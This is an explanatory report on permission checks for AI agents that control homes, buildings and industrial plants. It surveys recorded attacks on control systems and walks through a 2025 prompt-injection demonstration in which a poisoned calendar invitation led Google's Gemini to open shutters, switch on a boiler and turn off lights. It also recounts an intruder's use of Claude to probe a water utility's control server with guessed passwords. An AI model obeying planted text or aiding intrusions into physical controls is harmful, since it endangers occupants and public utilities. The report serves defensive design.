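# Permissions for AI agents that control physical devices and infrastructure

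## How language models come to operate locks, heating and machinery

A language model only produces text. It can operate a lock or a boiler when somebody connects it to programs that turn some of that text into commands, and engineers call the resulting system an agent. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a program and its inputs, such as a request to unlock a particular door. The request usually passes through several other programs before an actuator, such as a lock, valve, relay or motor, moves. Any of those programs can include a permission check.

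Language models controlled household devices in research prototypes before they did so in ordinary homes. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the model picks a tool, the tool reads or changes something in the house, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. Ordinary households followed in June 2024, when Home Assistant, a free program that people run at home as a hub for their devices, first let models from Google and OpenAI control those devices. Before that release, users could chat with a model but it could not switch anything on, according to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the average of 21 connected devices that US households owned in 2025 as a reason for wanting an agent.

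### From "warm the bedroom" to a warm bedroom

Suppose somebody says "warm the bedroom" to a speaker in a house with such a hub. The hub adds information to the request, including the user account and the device that picked it up. This is the first point for a permission check, a check on *identity*. It has two parts that people often confuse: authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what that person may do. In its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (the computers and networks that run physical processes), the US standards institute NIST describes an office badge reader that shows the difference. The reader passes the badge data to a door controller, which verifies the credential. A server that stores everyone's access privileges then approves or denies entry, so the door can stay locked even when the badge is genuine and its owner is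 using it. A kitchen speaker is less suited to authentication than a badge reader, because it may identify itself to the hub without identifying the person talking to it.

Next the hub lists the tools that the model will see, checking which devices somebody in the household has *exposed*, or marked as available to the assistant. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that a voice command might otherwise operate a lock or a garage door inadvertently. Its *Best practices with Assist* also recommends exposing only the bare minimum, but for reasons of speed and cost, since a long list of devices slows the matching of names and lengthens the text that the model has to process. Both recommendations are in line with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of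 Information in Computer Systems* set out this principle in 1975. Home set-ups tend to limit which devices the assistant can use but not for how long, so a lock exposed for one afternoon stays exposed until somebody changes the setting.

The model now has the request, the tools and some instructions, and it writes a tool call. "Warm" contains no number, so the model has to supply one. Yu and colleagues' agent, IoTGPT, which runs on Samsung's SmartThings platform, splits a vague request into subtasks, writes device commands with blanks in them, and fills the blanks from the user's stored preferences. If no relevant preference is stored, it uses a conservative default and flags the choice. It then checks by *confirmation*, showing the user the whole proposal once before anything runs. Rivkin and colleagues gave their model a tool for asking the user questions, but the model used it too often,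 and they had to write prompts discouraging its use.

According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the hub's software checks the incoming call's inputs against a schema, a written description of what the tool accepts. This check catches a temperature in the wrong format, but not a setting of 30 degrees in a nursery unless somebody wrote a limit into the schema. A *policy guard*, a fixed program outside the model that allows or denies each command by written rules, could also run at this point.

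The hub then carries out the command. A thermostat command includes a target temperature and, optionally, a mode such as heating or cooling. According to Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature*, the thermostat keeps its current mode if the command omits the mode. A valid request for 22 degrees can therefore pass every check so far and still leave the bedroom cold, because the thermostat has been in cooling mode since August.

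The model plays no part from here on. A sensor measures the room, and a controller compares the reading with the target and opens or closes a valve. NIST calls this arrangement a control loop, and thermostats, cruise control and refineries all use it. Any limits inside the device, such as a maximum water temperature in the boiler, are the last check on the path, and they still hold if every program above them has gone wrong.

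The hub returns a result or an error to the model, which can then read the thermostat's reported state. According to Home Assistant's documentation, this includes measured values, targets and active modes. The first result shows only that the thermostat accepted the target temperature. The bedroom may take half an hour to warm, and may not warm at all if a window is open, so an agent that reports success from that result alone has no evidence that the room has warmed.

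Requests can also come from outside the home. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how apps such as Claude or ChatGPT can control a home through a common standard for linking models to tools. The hub offers these apps a narrow set of tools limited to exposed devices and a broad set that can perform any action. A new installation offers both sets and requires an administrator's account. This combines strong authentication with very wide authorisation. In June 2024, by contrast, the developers gave models the smallest interface they had, which could only control devices and look up information.

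The tools also carry labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and a tool without labels counts as destructive by default. The labels mostly serve as advice to the model. They limit what it can do only when the owner turns on a read-only option, which removes every tool without the read-only label.

### Home, building and plant

In an office block or a chemical works, the path is the same but includes more machines. How much harm an error does, and to whom, depends on the setting.

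| | Home | Building | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment | Resident or landlord | An owner or operator, seldom the people inside | A company or a public utility |
| Who suffers from an error | Residents and guests | Occupants, most of whom gave no command | Workers, neighbours, distant customers, the environment |
| How fast things move | Heating in minutes, locks at once | Much the same, plus fire and alarm systems | Milliseconds to minutes |
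| How old the devices are | New gadgets attached to older boilers and wiring | Original to the building, or a later retrofit | Commonly 10 to 15 years, sometimes more |

NIST estimates that computers in a plant last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. The older devices often lack passwords, encryption or error logs, and have no spare memory for adding them. Operators can install updates only during a shutdown, which they have to schedule days or weeks ahead. A permission check for such a device therefore usually has to run on another machine placed in front of it. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of its guide in January 2026, but operators will replace the equipment in the field far more slowly than NIST revises the guide.

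Speed limits what a language model can do in an industrial plant. Yu and colleagues found that one earlier home agent took up to 151 seconds to handle a simple instruction. Models have become faster since, but one that needs even a second per answer cannot run a control loop that repeats every few milliseconds. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machinery in a fixed repeating cycle, runs that loop instead. An agent can at most change the target that the PLC works towards, or the PLC's program.

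Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, a water network or a railway. A control centre collects readings from remote sites at set intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends back new targets. For a single site such as a refinery, operators use a distributed control system, in which one supervisory computer coordinates many local controllers. People watch and adjust both kinds of system through screens. A building management system does a similar job for heating, lighting, doors and alarms.

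Engineers commonly describe these arrangements with the Purdue model, which stacks a plant's networks in levels. The descriptions here follow CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies:

- Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators.
- Level 1 holds the PLCs and other local controllers.
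- Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process or production line.
- Level 3 holds site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the agencies expect to find language models.

NIST recommends firewalls that let each level communicate only with adjacent levels, so that a machine on Level 4 cannot directly reach Levels 2, 1 or 0. A command from a model on the business network would have to pass through Level 3 and then Level 2 before reaching a PLC, and the plant's engineers can put a check at each crossing. They can also install a one-way gateway that carries data only upwards, so that the model can read the plant's temperatures but has no path for sending anything down. Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that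 brings the process to a safe state when readings pass preset limits.

A home has none of these layers. The same hub exchanges messages with a model in a distant data centre and drives the door lock. In the Purdue model, it connects to both the top and bottom levels, and any separation between them is software on the hub.

The plant needs its layers because errors there spread. NIST describes one possible chain of failures in the power grid. A communications failure leaves a supervisory system unable to monitor the grid, a large generator goes offline, and a substation loses power. The resulting blackout disrupts water treatment and pipelines that had nothing to do with the original fault.

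### Whose authority a command carries

Permission systems mostly decide whether to allow a command by checking who sent it. This check is less reliable for agents, because an agent sends commands under its owner's authority after reading text that many different people may have written.

The difficulty is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but nothing in the compiler's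 request showed whether it was relying on the user's authority or its own.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use authority they themselves lack. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the program a token for the output file but, having no token for the billing file, could not have caused the accident.

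In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies Hardy's idea to language models. He is more pessimistic than Hardy. A programmer can repair a compiler, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between the two, which makes it "inherently confusable". In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's example is a CV with hidden text telling the screening model to approve the applicant. In a home, the text might be in a calendar entry, as it was in the 2025 demonstration against Google's Gemini assistant.

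Researchers are trying to train models to ignore such text, or to mark data more clearly, and David C grants that this makes attacks less likely to succeed. He doubts that it will ever eliminate the risk, and the remaining risk matters for a door lock. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the agent's tools can do, and to focus on safeguards outside the model. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. A stranger may not unlock the front door, so an agent that is reading a stranger's email should have no unlocking tool.

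A home hub could partly enforce that rule today. Home Assistant builds a new tool list for each request and lets developers vary it by context. The context it supplies covers the conversation agent, the assistant, the language, the account and the device. But the rule depends on the origin of any text the model reads while handling the request, and the context has no field for that.

### Why a physical command is different

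Software permissions generally rely on three assumptions that don't reliably hold for a boiler or a pump: that a command does the same thing each time, that a mistake is reversible, and that refusing is the safe choice.

The effects of a command to a physical device can last after the command is reversed. An agent can set the heating back to its old value, but that does not mend a pipe that froze in the meantime. An action is irreversible when its consequences cannot be undone, even if the device returns to its earlier state. By that standard, unlocking a door for ten seconds may be irreversible, because someone could enter in that time.

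The danger also depends on the state of the room or the plant. Opening a valve may be routine while a tank is empty and disastrous while it is full. A rule that always permits or always forbids "open valve" is wrong in one of the two cases, so a useful guard needs sensor readings as well as the command. It also needs the correct device type. Home Assistant mentions a main water valve that the hub has on record as an ordinary switch, so the voice command "open the valve" fails. More seriously, a rule protecting valves by type would not cover this one, although it is the most important valve in the house.

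People often grant permission for actions that will happen later. Yu and colleagues distinguish direct commands, which run immediately, from trigger-action rules, which the platform installs and runs whenever their conditions are met. A user who approves "turn on the heater when the bedroom is cold" is allowing the heater to turn on every time the room gets cold, even if a blanket has fallen on the heater.

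Refusing a command can also be dangerous. Security engineers like systems to fail closed, meaning that they deny a command whenever information needed for the decision is missing or invalid. NIST describes a rail control system that orders a train to stop before it enters a flooded section. A permission check that blocked this order because one position reading was missing would let the train continue into the water. Similarly, a lock that fails closed keeps out burglars but may trap a family during a fire. NIST says that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", and that access controls must not hamper people responding to an emergency. This is right, but designers still have to work out which state is safe for each device.

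### Honest error, a misled agent, stolen access

Harm can begin in three different ways. They need separating, because a defence against one may do nothing about another.

An agent can make mistakes without anyone attacking it. It may mishear a request, guess badly, or invent something. Yu and colleagues found that a model asked to prepare a bedroom for sleep may try to adjust smart blinds in a room that has none, or choose a mode that the air conditioner does not support. These mistakes are harmless because the device rejects the command. Valid commands that are wrong are more troubling, because the device carries them out.

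An agent that is working as designed can still be misled by planted instructions or bad sensor readings. CISA and its partners list prompt injection and poor data among the risks of using AI in industrial plants. They also list false alarms, which distract the operators who would have to notice the problem.

An attacker can send commands directly by using somebody's password or the agent's own login, or by finding a controller that never had a password. This doesn't require misleading a person or an agent, and it may not require a language model. NIST notes that several operators at a plant may share one login, which makes such an attack harder to investigate.

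A login screen helps against theft but not against a model that misunderstands its rightful owner. A filter for suspicious text helps only against planted instructions. Asking a person to confirm each command helps with honest errors if the person reads the request, and with theft only if the thief is not the one confirming. A fixed limit, such as a rule against unlocking after midnight, works in all three cases because the lock receives the same command whatever the cause. The rule also blocks legitimate requests, such as one from a teenager who forgot a key.

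### What each kind of evidence can show

A recorded incident proves that an outcome is possible with real equipment and defences, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unreported. A demonstrated attack proves that a product was vulnerable at the time, though the vendor may have fixed the flaw soon after. Product documentation is good evidence of which settings exist and what their defaults are, but it doesn't show what households do with them.

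Field trials measure energy use and comfort in occupied buildings under real weather. They are usually too short and too closely watched to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten thousand commands. Official guidance collects the judgement of people who know industrial plants well, but usually lacks a measured effect for each recommendation. Laboratory experiments can repeat a dangerous command hundreds of times, with and without a safeguard, though the rooms and plants are mostly simulated and contain only the hazards the experimenters thought of. Studies of people can test whether anybody reads confirmation requests, but volunteers in a half-hour session may well be more attentive than a resident facing the fortieth request of the week.

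Success rates go out of date fastest. Rivkin and colleagues' agent completed 75% of 50 household tasks in 2023, against 30% for the systems they compared it with. Current models are much more capable, so that figure is a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed today, although the thermostat it controls may well be the same.

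## Recorded attacks on industrial and building controls

Attackers have been sending unauthorised commands to pumps, valves and circuit breakers since at least 2000. In the best-documented cases, they usually found a controller that accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it, or logged in with a working password. Few of these break-ins were especially sophisticated. An authorised agent also has a working login, so the cases most relevant to agents are those in which no safeguard beyond the login could block a command.

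### Access that nobody withdrew

Early in 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began stopping when they should have been running, and some of their alarms never reached the control centre. Vitek Boden was causing the faults by driving around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a controller that could imitate a pumping station. He had resigned from the contractor that installed the pumps' radio control system, and the council had turned him down for a job. Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, in their 2008 case study, count at least 46 episodes up to 23 April, when police stopped his car. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel.

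Boden had no account that the council could have cancelled, though he is a standard example of a former insider whose access nobody revoked. The pumping stations acted on any properly formed radio message and could not check who sent it. To stop him, the council would have needed to authenticate every message with a credential it could revoke when a contractor's employee left.

On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen staff passwords to log in remotely to the systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control software. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

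The remote connection required only a password, so a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, would have made the stolen passwords much less useful. Once inside, the attackers could open breakers at one substation after another. Requiring a colleague's approval to open more than a few breakers in an hour would at least have slowed the blackout. Unlike a second proof of identity, this limit would also restrain an agent that had a valid login but had misread the state of the grid.

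### Default and weak passwords

In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began taking over PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff switched a pressure-boosting station to manual operation after a hostile message appeared on its controller. The attackers compromised at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and six other agencies. They also replaced the controllers' programs with their own code, which the agencies were still finding in 2026. The devices were reachable from the internet, and many still had the factory password, which, if changed, would have kept these attackers out of most of them.

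On 7 April 2025, somebody used a control panel on the internet to fully open a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway. It stayed open for about four hours before anyone noticed. This released roughly 500 extra litres of water a second, but the river could carry far more, so nobody was hurt and nothing broke. The dam's operators suspected a weak password, and the head of Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. A stronger password might have kept the intruder out, but the valve could also have had its own limit, such as closing after ten minutes unless somebody on site confirmed the opening.

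### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat-and-power plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, part of Poland's national system for responding to computer incidents, likened the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) because the attackers' only aim was destruction.

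The physical results were mild. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the units that the grid operator uses to monitor and control each site. The operator lost remote control, but the turbines and panels kept generating because they did not need the connection to run. At the large heat-and-power plant, security software blocked a program the attackers had planted to wipe the plant's data, and the heating stayed on.

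The attackers entered the wind farms through a firewall that also served as the gateway for remote workers. It was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Several of the farms had divided their networks into segments, as guidance recommends, but the same firewall controlled traffic between the segments, and the attackers had administrator rights on it. The separation therefore depended on the security of one machine, a weakness that home hubs share.

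A second heat-and-power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, fared worse. At around seven that morning, its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers got in through one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for exchanging data with its sites. On that network they found a controller at the plant that still had its default administrator password, and from there they could reach the plant's main controllers. They explored for a week, then stopped several of the controllers and locked them with new passwords. The plant's operators reset the devices, reloaded backups, and had the plant running again before any customer lost heat or electricity.

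A changed password might have prevented this too, but the plant had also given the first controller far more access than it needed. Its job was to communicate with the grid operator, yet it could connect to the equipment that ran the turbine. CERT Polska recommends allowing such a device only the connections it needs, an application of the principle of least privilege. The private network had a similar fault, because any device on it could contact any other.

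In July 2026 the FBI and its partners listed private mobile networks among the ways to isolate equipment that connects by cellular modem. CERT Polska, however, advises plants to treat a private network that they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet. The two recommendations are compatible if the network's operator blocks traffic between the connected devices, but CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that this traffic was commonly allowed in Poland.

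### Controllers left open to reprogramming

An attacker who can change a controller's program can do more than one who can only send it commands, because the program often contains the limits that block dangerous commands.

In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut itself down. Investigators found that attackers had been tampering with its safety instrumented system, the plant's separate emergency controls. FireEye, the security company that published the first detailed account, named the malware Triton and concluded that the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage, when some of the safety controllers failed an internal check and stopped the process. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming whatever passwords the attackers had, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

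Nine years later, US agencies still give the same advice. Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has been connecting to exposed PLCs from several manufacturers, copying their programs and replacing them with altered versions. At one American site, according to the FBI, the altered program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that the attackers had disabled shutdown and alarm logic and falsified the data on operators' screens, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

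The agencies advise owners of controllers with a physical mode switch to keep it in the "run" position, move it only for updates, and return it immediately afterwards. They also advise checking the program on the controller first, because turning the switch to "run" after an intrusion locks in the attacker's version. The switch is an unusually strong permission check because no one can turn it over the network. But it protects only the program, so an intruder or an agent could still change ordinary settings while the switch is in "run".

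The clearest case in a building comes from Germany, where in October 2021 an engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers it had installed in an office building. The devices used KNX, a common standard for building devices. Attackers had reached the system through an unsecured internet connection and wiped about three-quarters of the devices. The owners had never set the system's security key, a password that prevents reprogramming, so the attackers were able to set their own and lock the wiped devices. People in the building had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers until a security company, Limes Security, recovered the key.

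### Oldsmar, which may not have been an attack

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the pointer on his screen move and the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once, and the water never became dangerous. Three days later the county sheriff announced that somebody had broken in through the plant's remote-access software. According to official advisories issued soon after, the plant's computers shared a single password for remote access.

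Later accounts cast doubt on whether an intrusion occurred. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" and said the same employee had probably changed the setting by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted outside intrusion had started the incident. Many articles and talks still present Oldsmar as a hacker's attempt to poison a town, which the evidence no longer supports.

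The case remains useful because, on either account, the control software had no fixed upper limit on the dose and accepted one 111 times the normal level. Such a limit would have blocked the change, whoever made it.

### Running the pumps by hand

The largest recent case, which also has the fewest published details, occurred on 26 and 27 July 2026, when attackers targeted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Only four cities had publicly described effects, according to The Hacker News (2026). Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water. The attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, and Maple Plain then declared a local emergency. In Plymouth, the attackers compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

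Staff at the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, isolated the faulty system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, according to ASIS International. The town's water tower usually holds enough water for two days. News coverage made the incident sound worse than it was. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) ran under a headline crediting the tower with saving the town. Plymouth disconnected its controllers from the cellular network and ran the equipment manually.

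Officials had not disclosed how the attackers got into the Minnesota water utilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. People outside the investigation therefore cannot tell which permission failed. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by early August, and the federal government had not confirmed the suspicion that Iran was responsible, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

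In Aliquippa, Ukraine, Plymouth and the German office building, people limited the harm by operating equipment by hand. But in a SANS survey cited in November 2026 by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. If an owner gives the routine work to an agent, staff get less practice and may well lose some of their ability to operate equipment by hand.

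### Which control was missing

The table groups the cases by missing control, so some appear more than once. It omits the Minnesota case because the technical details are not public. The last column gives a judgement on whether the same control would limit an agent the owner had authorised.

| Missing control | Cases | Would it limit an authorised agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong password that only the right people know | Unitronics controllers, 2023; Bremanger, 2025 (suspected); second Polish heat-and-power plant, 2025; Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | No, because the agent has a valid login |
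| Tight limits on permanent remote access | Ukraine, 2015; Polish wind farms, 2025; Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | Partly, if the access ends when the task does |
| Withdrawal of a former worker's access | Maroochy, 2000 | Only after the owner has retired the agent |
| A lock against reprogramming | Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017; German office building, 2021; US controllers, 2026 | Yes, if the agent cannot open the lock |
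| A safety layer beyond the sender's reach | Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017; US controllers, 2026 | Yes |

The Saudi plant had a separate safety layer, but the attackers could reach it. At the American sites, the attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic that was part of the program they had altered.

Passwords account for more of these cases than any other control, but they are the least relevant to agents. Setting priorities for agent permissions from the incident record would therefore put too much effort into authentication. The lower rows of the table and simple limits on values such as Oldsmar's lye dose are a better guide.

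### Attackers who use language models

Official warnings in 2026 describe attackers using AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster. The most relevant to physical equipment is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the NSA issued in August with CISA, the FBI and two other departments. Attackers were searching for Siemens controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write scripts that could read and change the controllers' memory. Their targets included safety versions of the controllers, and the most affected sectors included commercial facilities, energy, water and chemicals. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption, and reported no physical damage from the scripts.

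The attackers disguised these scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The NSA and its partners advise owners to watch for connections from unexpected computers, activity outside working hours, and timing that suggests a script rather than a person. An authorised agent could produce all of these signs. An owner who connects one to a plant would need to give it its own identity and a known list of permitted actions, or monitoring staff would have trouble telling it from an intruder.

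The industry coalition's November report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, cites warnings about AI-generated scripts that appear to come from the August advisory. Its 18 recommendations include more secure products and better protection for old equipment that cannot take updates. In *New report urges stronger OT security...* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called it all great advice that the industry had needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argued that such reports underestimate how hard it is to replace or isolate a system when taking it offline could interrupt power or water. The default passwords in Poland and Pennsylvania support his point that the advice is overdue, although changing a password is much easier than replacing a controller.

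On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a broader warning about campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau described the attacks as "SI-enabled". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order tells agencies to use for AI, and does not mean that the attackers had a superhuman system. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explained that the attackers' tools automate the steps of an intrusion from first survey to data theft, while people still choose the targets and supervise. The warning is weak evidence about attacks on controllers, because a water company can be a victim of such a campaign without anyone having touched its pumps.

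CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the same week, mentions "numerous incidents" involving such tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gives no count and does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. It found that the tools let attackers work faster and target more organisations, using the same methods and exploiting the same flaws as before. Its recommended defences include least privilege.

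Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and, in January, into the office network of the water utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, a research company, recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. The attacker showed no sign of having planned to target industrial equipment, but while surveying the network, Claude identified a server linking the offices to the utility's control systems as important and looked for a way in. It then tried a long list of likely passwords on the login page, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

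People in the industry disagree about how much AI changes the threat. Doc McConnell, a former branch chief at CISA, argues that AI mostly increases the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks" (Alspach 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). In the same article, Samuel Linares of Accenture warns that current models can guide someone who knows nothing about industrial equipment into doing very dangerous things with it. Dragos mostly agrees with McConnell because it has seen no new industrial techniques from the models, but it also found that Claude supplied knowledge of control systems that the attacker seemed to lack.

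Both may be right. A plant with exposed controllers and default passwords was already easy to attack, and AI lets more people do it. Rare equipment used to give a plant some protection because few attackers would bother to learn how it worked. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security estimates that this now takes about three dollars and three minutes with a model. His estimate is surely rough, but it is hard to dispute that the effort required has fallen. Models have also improved a great deal since January, so the failure in Monterrey is poor evidence of what a similar attacker could do today.

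### No recorded harm from an authorised agent

None of these accounts from officials and investigators describes physical harm caused by a language-model agent that the equipment's owner had authorised. In Monterrey, a model acting as an agent targeted a water utility's controls during a wider task without being specifically told to, but an intruder was using it.

This is only slightly reassuring, because few owners have given agents access to industrial controls, and those who have did so recently. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that some early adopters are exploring agents in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms. With so few in use, even a fairly high accident rate might not have produced a public case yet. An accident might also be recorded as an equipment fault or an operator's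 mistake, particularly if nobody had kept a log of the agent's tool calls.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators publish detailed accounts of only a handful of cases a year, a small and unrepresentative share of what happens. In a survey by SANS (2025), 21.5% of organisations reported a security incident in their industrial systems during the year, and 40% of those incidents disrupted operations. That suggests about one organisation in twelve had a disruptive incident, although respondents may not be typical.

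The attack on the second Polish plant nearly went unrecorded. Maintenance was under way that morning, so the plant's managers assumed that a contractor's engineer had made an error and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the attackers had ruined the controller they came through and partly because the plant's staff had erased logs when they reset the other controllers. Resetting them was the right decision with the heating at stake, but the logs might have shown exactly what the attackers did. Lee argues that too many operators cannot work out whether an incident was caused by an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. His company sells the monitoring he recommends, but the Polish case supports his argument.

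Investigators can also disagree about a case they have studied closely. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure behind the Polish attacks overlapped heavily with that of a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Lee attributes the attacks to Electrum, the group he holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The choice of permissions for a turbine doesn't depend on which attribution is correct, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about confident accounts of an attacker's aims.

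Failed attacks are even harder to count. When a key switch stops an intruder, the plant's operators have nothing to report and may not even know about the attempt. The attempt in Monterrey became public only because researchers obtained the attacker's own files. One rare figure comes from an October 2026 campaign that the security company CrowdStrike traced to a group in China, which used one of the AI tools in the FBI's warning. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine, according to The Hacker News. That figure covers office networks, and no comparable one exists for controllers, so it is impossible to tell from the record how often a given permission check has worked.

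Attacks by people are also an imperfect guide to what a misled agent would do. The attackers in Poland wanted to cause damage, spent a week preparing, and changed passwords to slow the recovery. An agent that misreads a sensor has no such plan, so operators could probably recover more easily from its mistakes. But CERT Polska lists ten steps that the attackers completed before they could disrupt the plant, and defenders had a chance to stop them at each one. An authorised agent with access to the same controllers would start after the tenth step, and it might send commands every day for years.

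## The 2025 demonstration against Google's home assistant

By February 2025, three researchers had found that they could operate the windows, boiler and lights in a home by sending its owner a calendar invitation. The owner's assistant, Google's Gemini, sent the commands, so the researchers did not need a password or access to any of the devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* as part of a larger study of Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The three work at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and SafeBreach, a security company.

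The researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts. They reported the results to Google on 22 February 2025, agreed to its request for 90 days to develop fixes, and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. They sorted 14 attack scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

| Class | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|
| Planted text alters one conversation | Offensive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
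| Planted text enters the assistant's long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| The assistant misuses the tool it was already using | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| The assistant calls a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| The assistant opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

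Nassi and colleagues count 14 demonstrations, but three of the scenarios rest partly on inference or earlier work. They argue that phishing would work the same way as the spam attack, and that an attacker could build a worm from the email theft. For disinformation, they rely on a blog post by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. They carried out all three home scenarios.

### What happened in the home

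The researchers put their text in the title of a meeting invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the calendar, including that title. Gemini did not operate the device until the user thanked it for the answer.

Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that in a Tel Aviv flat, the lights went out, the boiler came on, and smart shutters over four windows rolled up together. The study itself refers to opening windows, but raising a shutter lets people see in and helps a burglar only if the window behind it is open or easy to force.

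The attacker had to know the victim's email address and get the invitation into the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default. They also noted Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. A stricter setting would do little to stop a colleague or former friend, whom the calendar may already treat as known.

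The attack also required the home to have a connected device that Gemini could operate without further approval. The researchers mention that a burglar might want to unlock doors, but they do not report unlocking any. Google documents separate limits on locks and doors.

### Why the permission checks failed

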